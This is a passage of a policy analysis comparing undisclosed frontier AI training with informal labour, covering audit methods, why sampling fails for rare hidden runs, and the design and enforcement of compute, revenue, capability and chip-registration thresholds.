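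Auditors can also examine a developer's secrets without taking them away. AVERI, a non-profit that audits frontier AI companies, used a secure enclave in its audit of Google DeepMind. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's Carly Tryens describes the enclave as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further, proposing to record the traffic between a developer's servers and analyse it in a protected environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. For compute accounting, the answer could be the six shares in the table. But the design needs network taps, repeated calculations and physical monitoring, so it would take far more work to set up than an ordinary review of records.

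The third problem is independence, because an auditor whose client can replace it next year has a reason to avoid awkward findings. Miles Brundage of AVERI said the organization took no compensation for the DeepMind audit, and its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor that relies on a company's goodwill for access may still hesitate to criticize the company.

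Unpaid audits would also be hard to extend to every large developer every two weeks. Commercial firms could do more of the work, but they compete on price. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, called for rules for auditors under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. It argued that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Auditors would benefit from such rules, but the risk is real, because a company with something to hide would prefer the auditor who checked the least. A regulator could reduce that risk by choosing the auditor and charging the company a fixed fee.

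## How does shadow AI activity differ from informal labour?

Labour economists have long studied unreported work inside registered companies. According to *Labor Market Regulation and Informality*, off-the-books workers at these companies make up 40% of informal employment in Brazil and 56% in Mexico. A tax office may know about a company but not about some of its staff, much as a regulator may know about an AI developer but not about its unreleased models.

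Informal labour is a natural comparison for shadow AI activity. Economists have learned a good deal about why people work off the books and how to count them. Some of their findings apply to AI, but their best methods depend on the large number of informal workers.

### Informal jobs, informal businesses and the shadow economy

Informal employment means work that labour law, tax or social insurance does not effectively cover, either in law or in practice. Labour statisticians adopted this definition at an international conference in 2023, according to People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*. The term applies to jobs, whereas the "informal sector" refers to businesses, mostly small and unregistered ones. A cashier whom a registered supermarket pays in cash, with no social insurance, has an informal job outside the informal sector. The earliest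 international standard, from 1993, dealt only with jobs in the informal sector, and statisticians added other informal jobs ten years later (Frosch, 2023, *Statistical standards on the Informal economy*).

"Shadow economy" usually refers to output or income rather than jobs. A broad definition includes all economic activity that escapes regulation, taxation or official statistics. Some economists include drug dealing and other crimes, while others count only goods and services that would be legal if the seller declared them. Two estimates for the same country can therefore differ because they define the shadow economy differently.

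The words "in law or in practice" separate cases much as the terms for AI do. Some countries' labour laws leave out domestic workers, so a cleaner's job there can be informal even though the household breaks no rule, which resembles uncovered AI activity. A factory that keeps a machinist off the payroll to save on contributions is evading the law. A company that replaces its employees with contractors may be lawfully avoiding it, though courts often disagree about where avoidance becomes evasion. People Matters reports that in many countries nearly all dependent contractors, who rely on another business for their work, have informal jobs.

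The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, expected about 2.1 billion people to work informally in 2026 (Lennon, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, 2026). That is 57.7% of the world's workforce, according to Manila Bulletin's *Historically low jobless rates fail to lift millions from working poverty* (2026). The share has barely changed since 2015, and it reaches almost nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries (UN Statistics Division, *Decent work and economic growth*). Lennon puts the share at 51.1% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 3.6% in northern, southern and western Europe.

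The ILO can estimate even work done in private homes. In October 2026 it estimated that there were 80.0 million domestic workers, 66.5 million of them in informal jobs, according to WAM's *Domestic workers see progress but informality remains widespread* (2026).

### Why people and firms stay informal

An older explanation is that people work informally because they are shut out of the formal economy. Some workers want a formal job with a pension and sick pay but cannot get one. Some small businesses want to register but cannot manage the fees and paperwork. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto made the argument about businesses famous, and it led many governments to simplify registration.

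The World Bank report *Informality: Exit and Exclusion* (2007), by Guillermo Perry and colleagues, accepts that exclusion matters but argues that economists had paid too little attention to voluntary exit. Many people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of dealing with the state and decide against it. A street mechanic with no plans to expand may gain nothing from a licence. An unskilled worker may prefer more cash now to a pension scheme that works badly, especially where the government provides some health care to everyone. Larger firms and skilled professionals may declare only part of their income because they expect nobody to check.

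In *Informality and Development*, La Porta and Shleifer (2014) put more weight on low productivity. They used World Bank surveys of actual businesses, such as furniture makers, and left out street sellers, who produce even less. The average formal firm had 126 workers and the average informal one had 4. Informal firms added about 20% as much value per worker as formal ones, although this ranged from 1% in Congo to 70% in Cape Verde. College graduates ran 76% of formal firms and 7% of informal ones.

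Firms like these could not survive if they paid normal taxes and wages. Their owners also saw little to gain from registering. Most complained about a lack of finance, while fewer than 10% worried about licences and permits. Owners estimated that firms like theirs evaded about three-quarters of their taxes. La Porta and Shleifer conclude that, as a country gets richer, informality shrinks mainly because productive formal firms grow and displace informal ones, and only rarely because informal firms register.

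Informal firms vary a good deal around the average, however. *Labor Market Regulation and Informality* notes that some are as productive as some formal firms, which is hard to explain if informal firms simply can't afford to comply.

### Cheaper registration and stricter enforcement

Ulyssea (2018), in *Firms, Informality, and Development*, built a model of the Brazilian economy that has room for all of these explanations. Firms in the model differ in productivity. Each decides whether to register, and a registered firm also decides whether to hire some workers off the books. Fitting the model to Brazilian data gives an estimate of how many informal firms each explanation accounts for, which Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), in *Informality*, summarize:

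| Why the firm is informal | Share of informal firms | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of registering keeps it out | 9.3% | Cheaper registration |
| It could survive formally but earns more by not complying | 41.9% | Stricter enforcement |
| It is too unproductive to survive formally | 48.8% | Neither; enforcement might close it |

Cheaper registration would therefore lead few informal firms to register. Stricter enforcement could lead many more to do so, but inspectors cannot easily tell a firm avoiding taxes for profit from one that is barely surviving. Closing a firm that is barely surviving could leave its owner and workers without an income unless formal firms hired them.

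Experiments support both predictions. In a randomized experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, giving informal firms information had no effect on registration, and neither did waiving the fees and providing an accountant for a year. A visit from a municipal inspector raised the chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points. In Sri Lanka, refunding the cost of registration also had no effect, but about half of the eligible firms registered when researchers offered them a payment equal to two months' profit for the median firm.

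Enforcement can reduce formal employment even at registered firms. Ulyssea and colleagues describe a study of nearly half a million random workplace inspections in Mexico. Inspected firms moved some informal workers onto the payroll, but other informal workers lost their jobs and formal employees left for other firms. A year after a first inspection, formal employment at these firms was 11% lower than at similar firms that had not been inspected.

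In Ulyssea's model, the number of informal firms can also change without a matching change in the number of informal workers. If registration becomes cheaper, a firm may register and still hire off the books. Likewise, New York and Illinois could have more companies on their AI registers without knowing about more of the training.

### How economists measure what nobody reports

The simplest way to measure informal employment is to ask the workers. Interviewers visit a random sample of households and ask, for example, whether a person's employer pays into social insurance. Workers usually have less to fear from an honest answer than their employers do. Frosch says statisticians can now estimate informal employment for more than 100 countries.

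A fairly small sample is enough. If p is the share of workers with informal jobs and n is the number of people interviewed, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 10,000 interviews and a share of 58%, the margin of error is about one percentage point in either direction, and it is almost the same whether the country has 10 million workers or 100 million. Real surveys often interview several people in the same neighbourhood, which makes the margin somewhat wider.

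Labour inspections can uncover jobs that employers would deny. Inspectors often choose workplaces because someone has complained, so the workplaces they inspect have more violations than typical ones. Random inspections avoid that problem, but they cover only workplaces that inspectors know about.

Other methods estimate the whole shadow economy from its side effects. The currency-demand method assumes people pay for undeclared work in cash. Suppose a country holds $100 billion in cash, but a statistical model predicts it would hold only $80 billion if taxes were low. If each dollar of the extra $20 billion pays for $6 of activity in a year, the shadow economy is worth $120 billion. The Big Picture's *Measuring Underground Economy Can Be Done, but It Is Difficult* (2015) lists the usual objections. Some undeclared payments do not involve cash, cash may change hands at a different speed in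 the shadow economy, and people may hold more of it for reasons unrelated to tax.

Electricity offers another indirect measure, since an unregistered workshop needs power too. Kaufmann and Kaliberda, in *Integrating the unofficial economy into the dynamics of post-socialist economies*, applied it to countries that were leaving communism. The method assumes that total economic activity rises and falls roughly in line with electricity use. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

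| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 100 | 80 |
| Total activity, inferred from electricity | 100 | 80 |
| Official activity | 90 | 54 |
| Unofficial activity (the difference) | 10 | 26 |
| Unofficial share of the total | 10% | 32.5% |

Kaufmann and Kaliberda estimated that by the mid-1990s the unofficial economy produced more than a third of output in the former Soviet countries and about a quarter in Central and Eastern Europe. Their method treats the difference between official output and the output implied by electricity use as unofficial, so anything else that changes the relation between electricity and output distorts the estimate. *Electricity Intensity and Hidden Economy in Post-Socialist Countries*, which analysed 18 of these economies, found that shifts between industries explained more of the change in electricity use per unit of output than the unofficial economy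 did. For example, if steelworks keep running while less electricity-intensive businesses close, the method will show a growing shadow economy even if it hasn't grown.

The economist Friedrich Schneider produced widely quoted estimates for countries around the world with a statistical model called MIMIC, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It treats the shadow economy as a hidden quantity between things that should make it grow and things that should reveal it:

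shadow economy = a × tax burden + b × regulation + … + error

indicator = c × shadow economy + error

The indicators might include the amount of cash in use and the share of people with official jobs. A computer chooses the numbers a, b and c that best fit the data. However, the data can't determine the scale, because doubling the shadow economy in every year, along with a and b, while halving c gives exactly the same fit. Researchers can use the model to estimate that the shadow economy grew by a fifth, but they need an outside figure to tell whether it grew from 10% to 12% of the economy or from 20% to 24%. That figure often comes from another doubtful method, such as currency demand.

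The econometrician Trevor Breusch examined three uses of the model in *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models* and called the method "subjective and pliable in practice". The economist Edgar Feige went further and said Schneider's estimates were conceptually flawed, too poorly documented to replicate, and marked by "apparent manipulation of results". Schneider called the criticism severe and quite unfair, and defended his documentation and his way of setting the scale.

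The scale problem is serious whoever is right about Schneider's own work, but some estimates of the shadow economy still have value. La Porta and Shleifer compared expert surveys, business surveys, counts of self-employed people and electricity-based figures, and found broadly similar results. The informal economy produced 30 to 40% of output in the poorest quarter of countries and around 15 to 20% in the richest quarter.

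### Comparing informal labour with shadow AI

The table describes shadow activity near California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, where it differs most from informal labour. The capital figure assumes H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed and renting for $2 an hour.

| | Informal labour | Shadow AI activity near 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | About 2.1 billion workers | Probably a few dozen developers at most |
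| Typical size | Often one person or a firm of about four | A company with thousands of chips |
| Motive | Survival for many, higher profit for others | Profit or secrecy; none if the law simply does not apply |
| Capital needed | Often a few tools | About $140 million of computing for one run |
| Physical traces | Small and ordinary, though often visible from the street | Large buildings, heavy power use and chip purchases |
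| Who is harmed | Mainly the workers, and competitors who comply | Possibly many people who have never heard of the model |
| Who can complain | The worker, who may lose the job | Mostly employees, unless an accident reveals the model |
| Can a sample measure it? | Yes | No, if only a few runs are concealed |
| Main remedy | Bring people into legal protection | Watch a few large companies closely |

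AI supply chains also include informal workers, such as people who label training data or rate chatbot answers without social insurance. Their treatment is a matter for labour law, whatever the size of the model.

### What carries over

Fixed compliance costs are proportionally largest for small actors in both fields. A run that just reaches the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP needs about $140,000 of rented computing. If documenting a model cost a hypothetical $100,000 regardless of its size, that would add about 70% to the computing bill for such a run, but less than 0.1% for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

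A start-up near the lower threshold could therefore resemble a small workshop that cannot afford to register. A developer near the American threshold could not plausibly claim that it cannot afford to report, so if it fails to do so, it is more like the 41.9% of informal Brazilian firms that could comply but earn more by not complying. By analogy with the Brazilian experiments, simpler forms might help the start-up but would probably do little to get the large developer to report. Inspections would be more likely to work. The analogy is loose, since nobody has run such an experiment on AI companies.

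Inspections are also more limited for AI than they were in Belo Horizonte, where inspectors visited firms that were breaking a rule. A company whose training run lawfully stays below a threshold has no duty to report it, so an inspector would have nothing to enforce unless the law changed.

Size thresholds can also distort reported figures in both fields. A known AI developer could understate its total training compute to stay below a threshold, much as French firms declared exactly 49 employees to avoid rules that apply at 50.

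Electricity use is a better trace of AI than of most informal work at the level of a single building, but a worse one at the level of a country. A large cluster uses as much power as a town, while a tailor uses about as much as a household. However, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes about 70 million chip-hours. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that comes to 90 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 0.002% of the electricity the United States uses in a year. Kaufmann and Kaliberda were looking for a third of an economy, whereas no national statistic is accurate enough to reveal one training run.

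Estimates of missing AI chips share the electricity method's weakness, because the gap between chips sold and chips traced includes much besides hidden clusters.

### Why a sample cannot find a few hidden runs

Surveys work for informal employment because there are very many informal workers and each one barely affects the total. They don't work for concealed training runs, which are few in number and can each change the total substantially.

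Suppose a country has 10,000 sites with AI chips and developers are hiding a large training run at five of them. Inspectors choose 500 sites at random, which is 5% of the total, and always recognize a hidden run when they see one. The chance that they miss all five is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

A 5% sample of a country's workers would measure informal employment very precisely, but a sample of that size cannot produce the right estimate of hidden AI runs if the country has only five. The number found has to be multiplied by 20, so finding none gives an estimate of zero, finding one gives 20, which is four times the true number, and finding two gives 40.

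A better estimate of shadow AI activity would be of limited use. A labour ministry can plan pensions and inspections knowing only that about 58% of workers have informal jobs. An AI regulator that knew there were five hidden runs would still have to find them, because any danger comes from particular models. It would have to check every site large enough to matter, rather than a sample.

Surveys are also less reliable when respondents have something to hide. A worker answering a household survey usually isn't the one breaking the law, but a company answering a survey of AI developers would be the one evading the rule.

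A model like MIMIC could not fill the gap. Researchers might try to infer hidden training from chip prices, electricity demand and job advertisements, but they would need at least one reliable outside figure to set the scale. There are no confirmed cases of concealment to provide one, so they could make the estimate almost as large or as small as they liked.

Surveys are more promising for uncovered activity. Small developers far outnumber frontier ones, and a company with a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP risks no penalty by disclosing it. An anonymous survey could ask a few hundred small developers about their largest run and what they used it for. Some would decline to answer to protect trade secrets, and those with the largest runs might decline most often, which would make the estimate too low. The survey would still be a better guide than a list of models that companies chose to publicize.

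Sampling can also work inside one company, as in Dean and Larsen's proposed random sample of projects, provided that the company's log is complete.

### Protecting many people or watching a few companies

The person most directly harmed by informal work usually knows about it. An uninsured builder who falls from a roof knows who hired him and can go to a labour inspector, although many workers keep quiet because they need the job. The people a dangerous AI model might harm have no such relationship with its developer, and they can't complain about a model they don't know exists. The developer's staff therefore have a more important role in exposing violations than workers usually do when the harm falls on others.

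The purpose of registering informal workers is to protect them. The ILO's proposals for domestic workers include simpler registration, access to social insurance, minimum wages, limits on working time and better enforcement. Registration alone would not be enough for many informal workers. OECD's *Breaking the Vicious Circles of Informal Employment and Low‑Paying Work* finds that most workers in developing and emerging economies have jobs that are both informal and badly paid, and calls for policies that go beyond formalization.

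Registration gives an AI developer little protection and mainly benefits everyone else, so the regulator cannot expect developers to come forward out of self-interest. But strict enforcement is easier to justify than it is for informal labour. Closing an unlicensed food stall may take away a family's only income, whereas an audit of a company with more than $500 million in revenue threatens nobody's livelihood. That argument is weaker for a start-up with ten employees, and it does not justify treating every small developer as a suspect.

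Shadow AI activity and informal labour may also change in opposite directions over time. La Porta and Shleifer expect more productive formal firms to replace informal ones as economies grow. In AI, better algorithms could instead let developers build more powerful systems below a fixed threshold each year.

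## Would different thresholds leave less in the shadows?

To keep up with better algorithms, legislators can lower a compute threshold or base duties on something else, such as a company's revenue, a model's test results or the number of chips at a site. Any of these changes would put more activity on record, but it could also give developers a new reason to hide, and an authority would have to enforce it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, advised California's policy working group to consider how well a definition tracks risk and resists circumvention, and how clear and flexible it is.

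### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026, the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish favors the lower threshold because he thinks the higher one alone could miss highly capable models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because of the company's efficiency.

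David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold on 30 November. He argued that it is about 100 times below the compute used for leading models, roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and that rich laboratories could absorb the resulting costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). In October he had made a similar complaint about a draft federal bill from Anthropic, saying the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

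The text of the June proposal does not bear this out. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) would cover only developers that meet both of these conditions:

- They develop models that require more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats both conditions. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million in computing, so a start-up could well afford one. If the start-up had $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $60 million, it would have no obligations under the proposal. EconoTimes reports Sacks' objection without mentioning this exemption.

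The October bill is a separate document from the framework, but an Anthropic spokesperson said it represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted by thezvi. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the size test to the framework rather than to the bill. Whether the bill exempts small firms depends on how it defines a covered developer, and neither CNA nor Baker Botts quotes that definition. If the drafters left the size test out, Sacks' criticism of the bill would be much stronger.

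He also has some reason to say "eventually." A company with $20 million in AI revenue that triples every year would pass $500 million in three years. But compliance would then be a small expense. At a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would be 1% of the company's revenue.

Sacks' objection applies better to European law, which imposes its heavier duties starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, without a revenue floor. His comparison with 10²⁷ FLOP may also exaggerate the gap. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than ten times the proposed threshold to train.

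Anthropic's framework has a different gap because it would completely exempt small companies that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. In California, New York and Illinois, these companies must at least publish a report on release and report critical incidents. According to Baker Botts, the draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. If the bill keeps the exemption, more of the large developers' models would be reported, but some small developers' models above 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer be. In the framework, Anthropic opposes overriding state law without a rigorous federal regime, but a regime could be rigorous for large companies and still exempt small ones.

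The lower threshold would probably give large developers little new reason to hide, because complying would still cost them far less than settling for a weaker model would. Enforcement would also be fairly cheap, because there are few such companies and their size is hard to conceal. The framework's six-monthly risk reports would include any substantially riskier models that a company uses only internally.

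### Revenue and research spending

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other ways to distinguish AI models for regulation, including benchmark results, revenue, uses, number of users and number of parameters. One advantage of revenue is that companies already keep accounts, which tax authorities and investors check. A revenue threshold also doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because a company that earns $600 million is above a $500 million threshold however little compute it uses.

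The level of the threshold matters a good deal. An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. A company with $200 million in annual revenue would have been covered under the earlier revenue threshold but falls below the newer one.

New firms can escape a revenue test if they are funded by investors and use their models only in-house. A spending test could cover these firms, since training a frontier model always costs money, but a $1 billion threshold is far above the cost of one run. At the same rental price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about $140 million of computing, so a start-up could pay for two runs and its staff without reaching the threshold.

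A spending threshold of $100 million would cover that start-up, but on its own it would also cover drug companies and carmakers that spend heavily on AI research but never train a large model. Combining it with a compute threshold would exclude most of them.

Companies could also use accounting choices to avoid company-based rules. A search company that uses AI to choose advertisements could attribute most of its revenue to AI, or very little. A developer that buys chips instead of renting them may book much of the cost as capital spending, which the 2026 framework's spending test does not mention. An auditor can examine such choices, but the rules would need much more precise definitions.

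### Tests of what a model can do

A capability threshold would impose a duty when a model passes a particular test, for example by showing that it can carry out a serious cyberattack. Capability is closer to what regulators care about than compute or revenue, and a capability threshold could cover a small distilled model that compute thresholds would miss. Anthropic's framework suggests that such a threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models need less compute. Anthropic's own safety policy already lists capabilities that would call for stronger precautions.

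By the time a test reveals a danger, however, the developer has already trained the model and may have copied it to many machines or started using it. Someone also has to decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, argues that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on models that obviously pose no risk. If there were 5,000 new models a year and each test cost $200,000 (both figures are invented), testing them all would cost $1 billion a year, while testing only the 100 trained with the most compute would cost $20 million.

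Transformer proposes using compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what restrictions they need. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also recommends compute as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so a regulator could ask for tests of unfinished versions.

Those early tests would not always predict the final result. The same article reports that smaller versions of GPT-3 scored almost zero on arithmetic, and that scores rose suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored, but a regulator relying on a pass mark would still have trouble predicting them.

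The filter also misses efficient models below the compute line. Some versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 tried to correct this by including models with capabilities similar to those above the line, an approach Transformer calls "a bit of a fudge". An older model bill combined a tier starting at 10²⁴ FLOP with a higher tier for systems with dangerous or near-frontier capabilities. In *RTFB*, thezvi says the compute figure was too low.

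A capability threshold gives developers a reason to test their models badly. A model usually performs worse without tools or extended reasoning, so a company that wanted to avoid a duty could withhold both. Independent testers would reduce this problem, but they need access to the model and enough time and money to test it properly.

### Registering chips

A hardware rule would require the owner of any cluster of AI chips above a certain size to register it, regardless of the owner's revenue or whether a model is finished. Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement in 2025 that would set the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Rahman recommends a threshold for the chips' memory as well as their computing power, to make it harder to spread a large run over unregistered sites.

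Registration would show an authority where large models could be trained, including by start-ups that sell nothing, but not what the chips were being used for. It would also create a lot of paperwork. If 5% of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips were in small clusters averaging 30 chips, there would be about 34,000 such sites, many of them in universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

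Processing the forms would be manageable, taking about 37 full-time staff at two hours per form. Inspecting every site for two working days would take about 300 staff. Chip sellers could also do much of the registration at the time of sale, and the authority would then check resales and moves.

A higher registration threshold, such as 1,000 H100s per site, would reduce the regulator's work. A single site of that size would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regulator concerned only with runs that large could ignore smaller sites unless several worked together. But an owner who wanted privacy could keep each site just below 1,000 chips. Owners would have little reason to do this if registering meant only filling in a form, and much more if they expected that the government might later restrict registered machines.

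### Adding up runs and companies

Any of these thresholds is easier to escape if the law looks at each run or company separately. An aggregation rule says what to add together:

total compute = original run + later training + related runs

One workable rule would count the compute of any run whose output, such as model weights, training text or grades for answers, goes into the final model. SB 1047 had a narrower rule for fine-tuning. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP produced a separate covered model, while fine-tuning it with less produced a "derivative". Anyone writing a rule like that also has to decide whether two rounds of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP count together.

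The American state laws add up the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, for the $500 million test, but their compute counts refer to the developer. A group could have one subsidiary train a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another improve it with 5 × 10²⁵, then argue that neither had trained a frontier model. Counting affiliates' work on the same model together would defeat that argument. Adding up all their training regardless of the model would sometimes go too far, for example by treating 30 otherwise unrelated start-ups owned by one investor as a single developer.

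For a large integrated company, though, an annual total can avoid the double counting that arises when one teacher model produces several students. In the earlier example, the teacher took 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each of the five students took 5.1 × 10²⁵. Generating a separate batch of text for each student adds 4.5 × 10²⁵ in all, so the company's total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with every operation counted once. An annual total would also include small experiments, but the company would have to log them and let someone check the log against its chips.

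### Notice of planned runs

Rules could also require a developer to notify an authority when it plans to cross a threshold, as the EU already does at 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's framework calls for a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, when a developer releases a covered model, but it does not require notice before training.

Advance notice would be most useful if it began below the main threshold. In the earlier example, a company planned a run of 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cut it to 9.6 × 10²⁵ after reading the law. If the company had to give notice of any planned run above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the authority would have a record of both figures, although the cut would still be lawful avoidance.

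Plans change, so the company would also have to correct its notice, for example, whenever the expected total rose by more than 10%. The notices would need to be confidential because competitors could learn a lot from them. Developers would have little reason to lie in them unless the authority could refuse the run.

Someone also has to revise the thresholds. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and require Congress to approve any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after a two-year delay developers could train the kind of model the threshold was originally meant to cover with one-ninth of the compute. Anthropic's framework proposes an agency review at least once a year.

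Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The Act would give officials stronger powers to write rules. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called such powers "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft bill. Bullock added that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse strong powers. Faster updates would therefore need safeguards such as court review. A law allowing them may also be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

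### What happens as training needs fewer chips

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. It considers a system in which governments ban training above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would weaken the threshold. The threshold works only if training dangerous models requires large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe.

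Better algorithms undermine both conditions. A dangerous model may come to need less compute than the threshold allows, so governments have to lower it. It may also become trainable on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The range makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, these are the times until fewer chips could train an equally capable one in the same number of days:

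| Chips needed | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 16 | 5.9 years | 19 months |

Barnett assumes that governments want high confidence that nobody is breaking the rules, and that rival states will accept limits only if they can verify each other's compliance. He also assumes that restricting training is much easier than restricting use, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that its developer has deleted every copy. Barnett acknowledges that the sharp difference between training and use reflects current methods and may blur.

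He also says that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit rules based mainly on liability or company reports. His argument is therefore much stronger against a future ban than against a disclosure law like California's. A capability that is dangerous when it first appears may also be less dangerous later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that responsible leading developers could give others time to prepare defences before the capability spreads.

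To slow the loss of control, Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large facilities. If distributed training improves, governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their maximum size, but lower limits would make tracking harder and more intrusive. He thinks governments should act early because there may be no clear sign that the point of no return is near.

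Publishing better training methods could make the problem worse. Plan A, a proposal for managing AI development, assumed that publishing them would be safe because authorities would monitor every cluster able to use them. backslashN questioned that assumption after McCandlish's disclosure.

This creates a dilemma for any government that tries to enforce a lower threshold against developers who hide. The table shows how small a secret site could be and still reach each compute total in 100 days, using H100s at 40% of their top speed.

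| Compute line | Chips needed | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3.8 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 380 kW |

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP covers more models that could be dangerous, but it also means looking for sites that use less than roughly 10 MW, the level at which satellite searches seem to work well. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a site uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses.

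The dilemma is much milder for disclosure by large companies. A regulator that already knows a company exists can ask about all of its models without searching for a building, so Anthropic's combination of a lower threshold and a minimum company size is relatively easy to enforce. But the minimum size leaves out small developers, who would be the hardest to find.

### Four invented developers

Alder is a large AI company with an efficient new model. Birch is a rich start-up that has not yet sold anything. Cedar is a small firm that has distilled a model for cyberattacks from a larger one. Dogwood is a media group whose three affiliates have each carried out one stage of training the same harmless video model.

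| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual AI revenue | $5 billion | None | $20 million | $300 million per affiliate |
| Annual AI research spending | $4 billion | $400 million | $60 million | $300 million in total |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ | Three stages of 4 × 10²⁵ |
| H100s at largest site | 50,000 | 40,000, rented | 800 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

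If all four obey the law, these rules would cover them as follows:

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, each affiliate counted separately | No | Yes | No | No |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, affiliates' work added up | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, companies of any size | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP with Anthropic's size floor | Yes | No | No | Only if affiliates' revenue is added up |
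| Revenue above $500 million or research above $1 billion | Yes | No | No | Only if affiliates' revenue is added up |
| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Only if someone tests it | No |
| Registration above 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration above 16 H100s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's size floor would exempt Birch, even though Birch used more than three times as much compute as Alder. Lowering the research limit to $100 million would cover Birch without affecting Cedar. Adding up Dogwood's three stages puts it over the 10²⁶ threshold, but the regulator gains only a report on a harmless model.

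Only a registration threshold of 16 chips is certain to cover Cedar, which would be listed as a small company with 800 chips among tens of thousands of other sites. Nothing on the form would distinguish Cedar from a firm that trains models to read X-rays. A capability test would, but only if Cedar submitted its model or someone already suspected the company.

The results change if the developers decide not to file. Alder's accounts and products would reveal it. Birch's cloud provider knows who is renting 40,000 chips, and Dogwood's ownership records connect its affiliates. Cedar draws about 1 MW, less than a large hospital, so it would be the hardest of the four to find even if legislators lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP to cover it.
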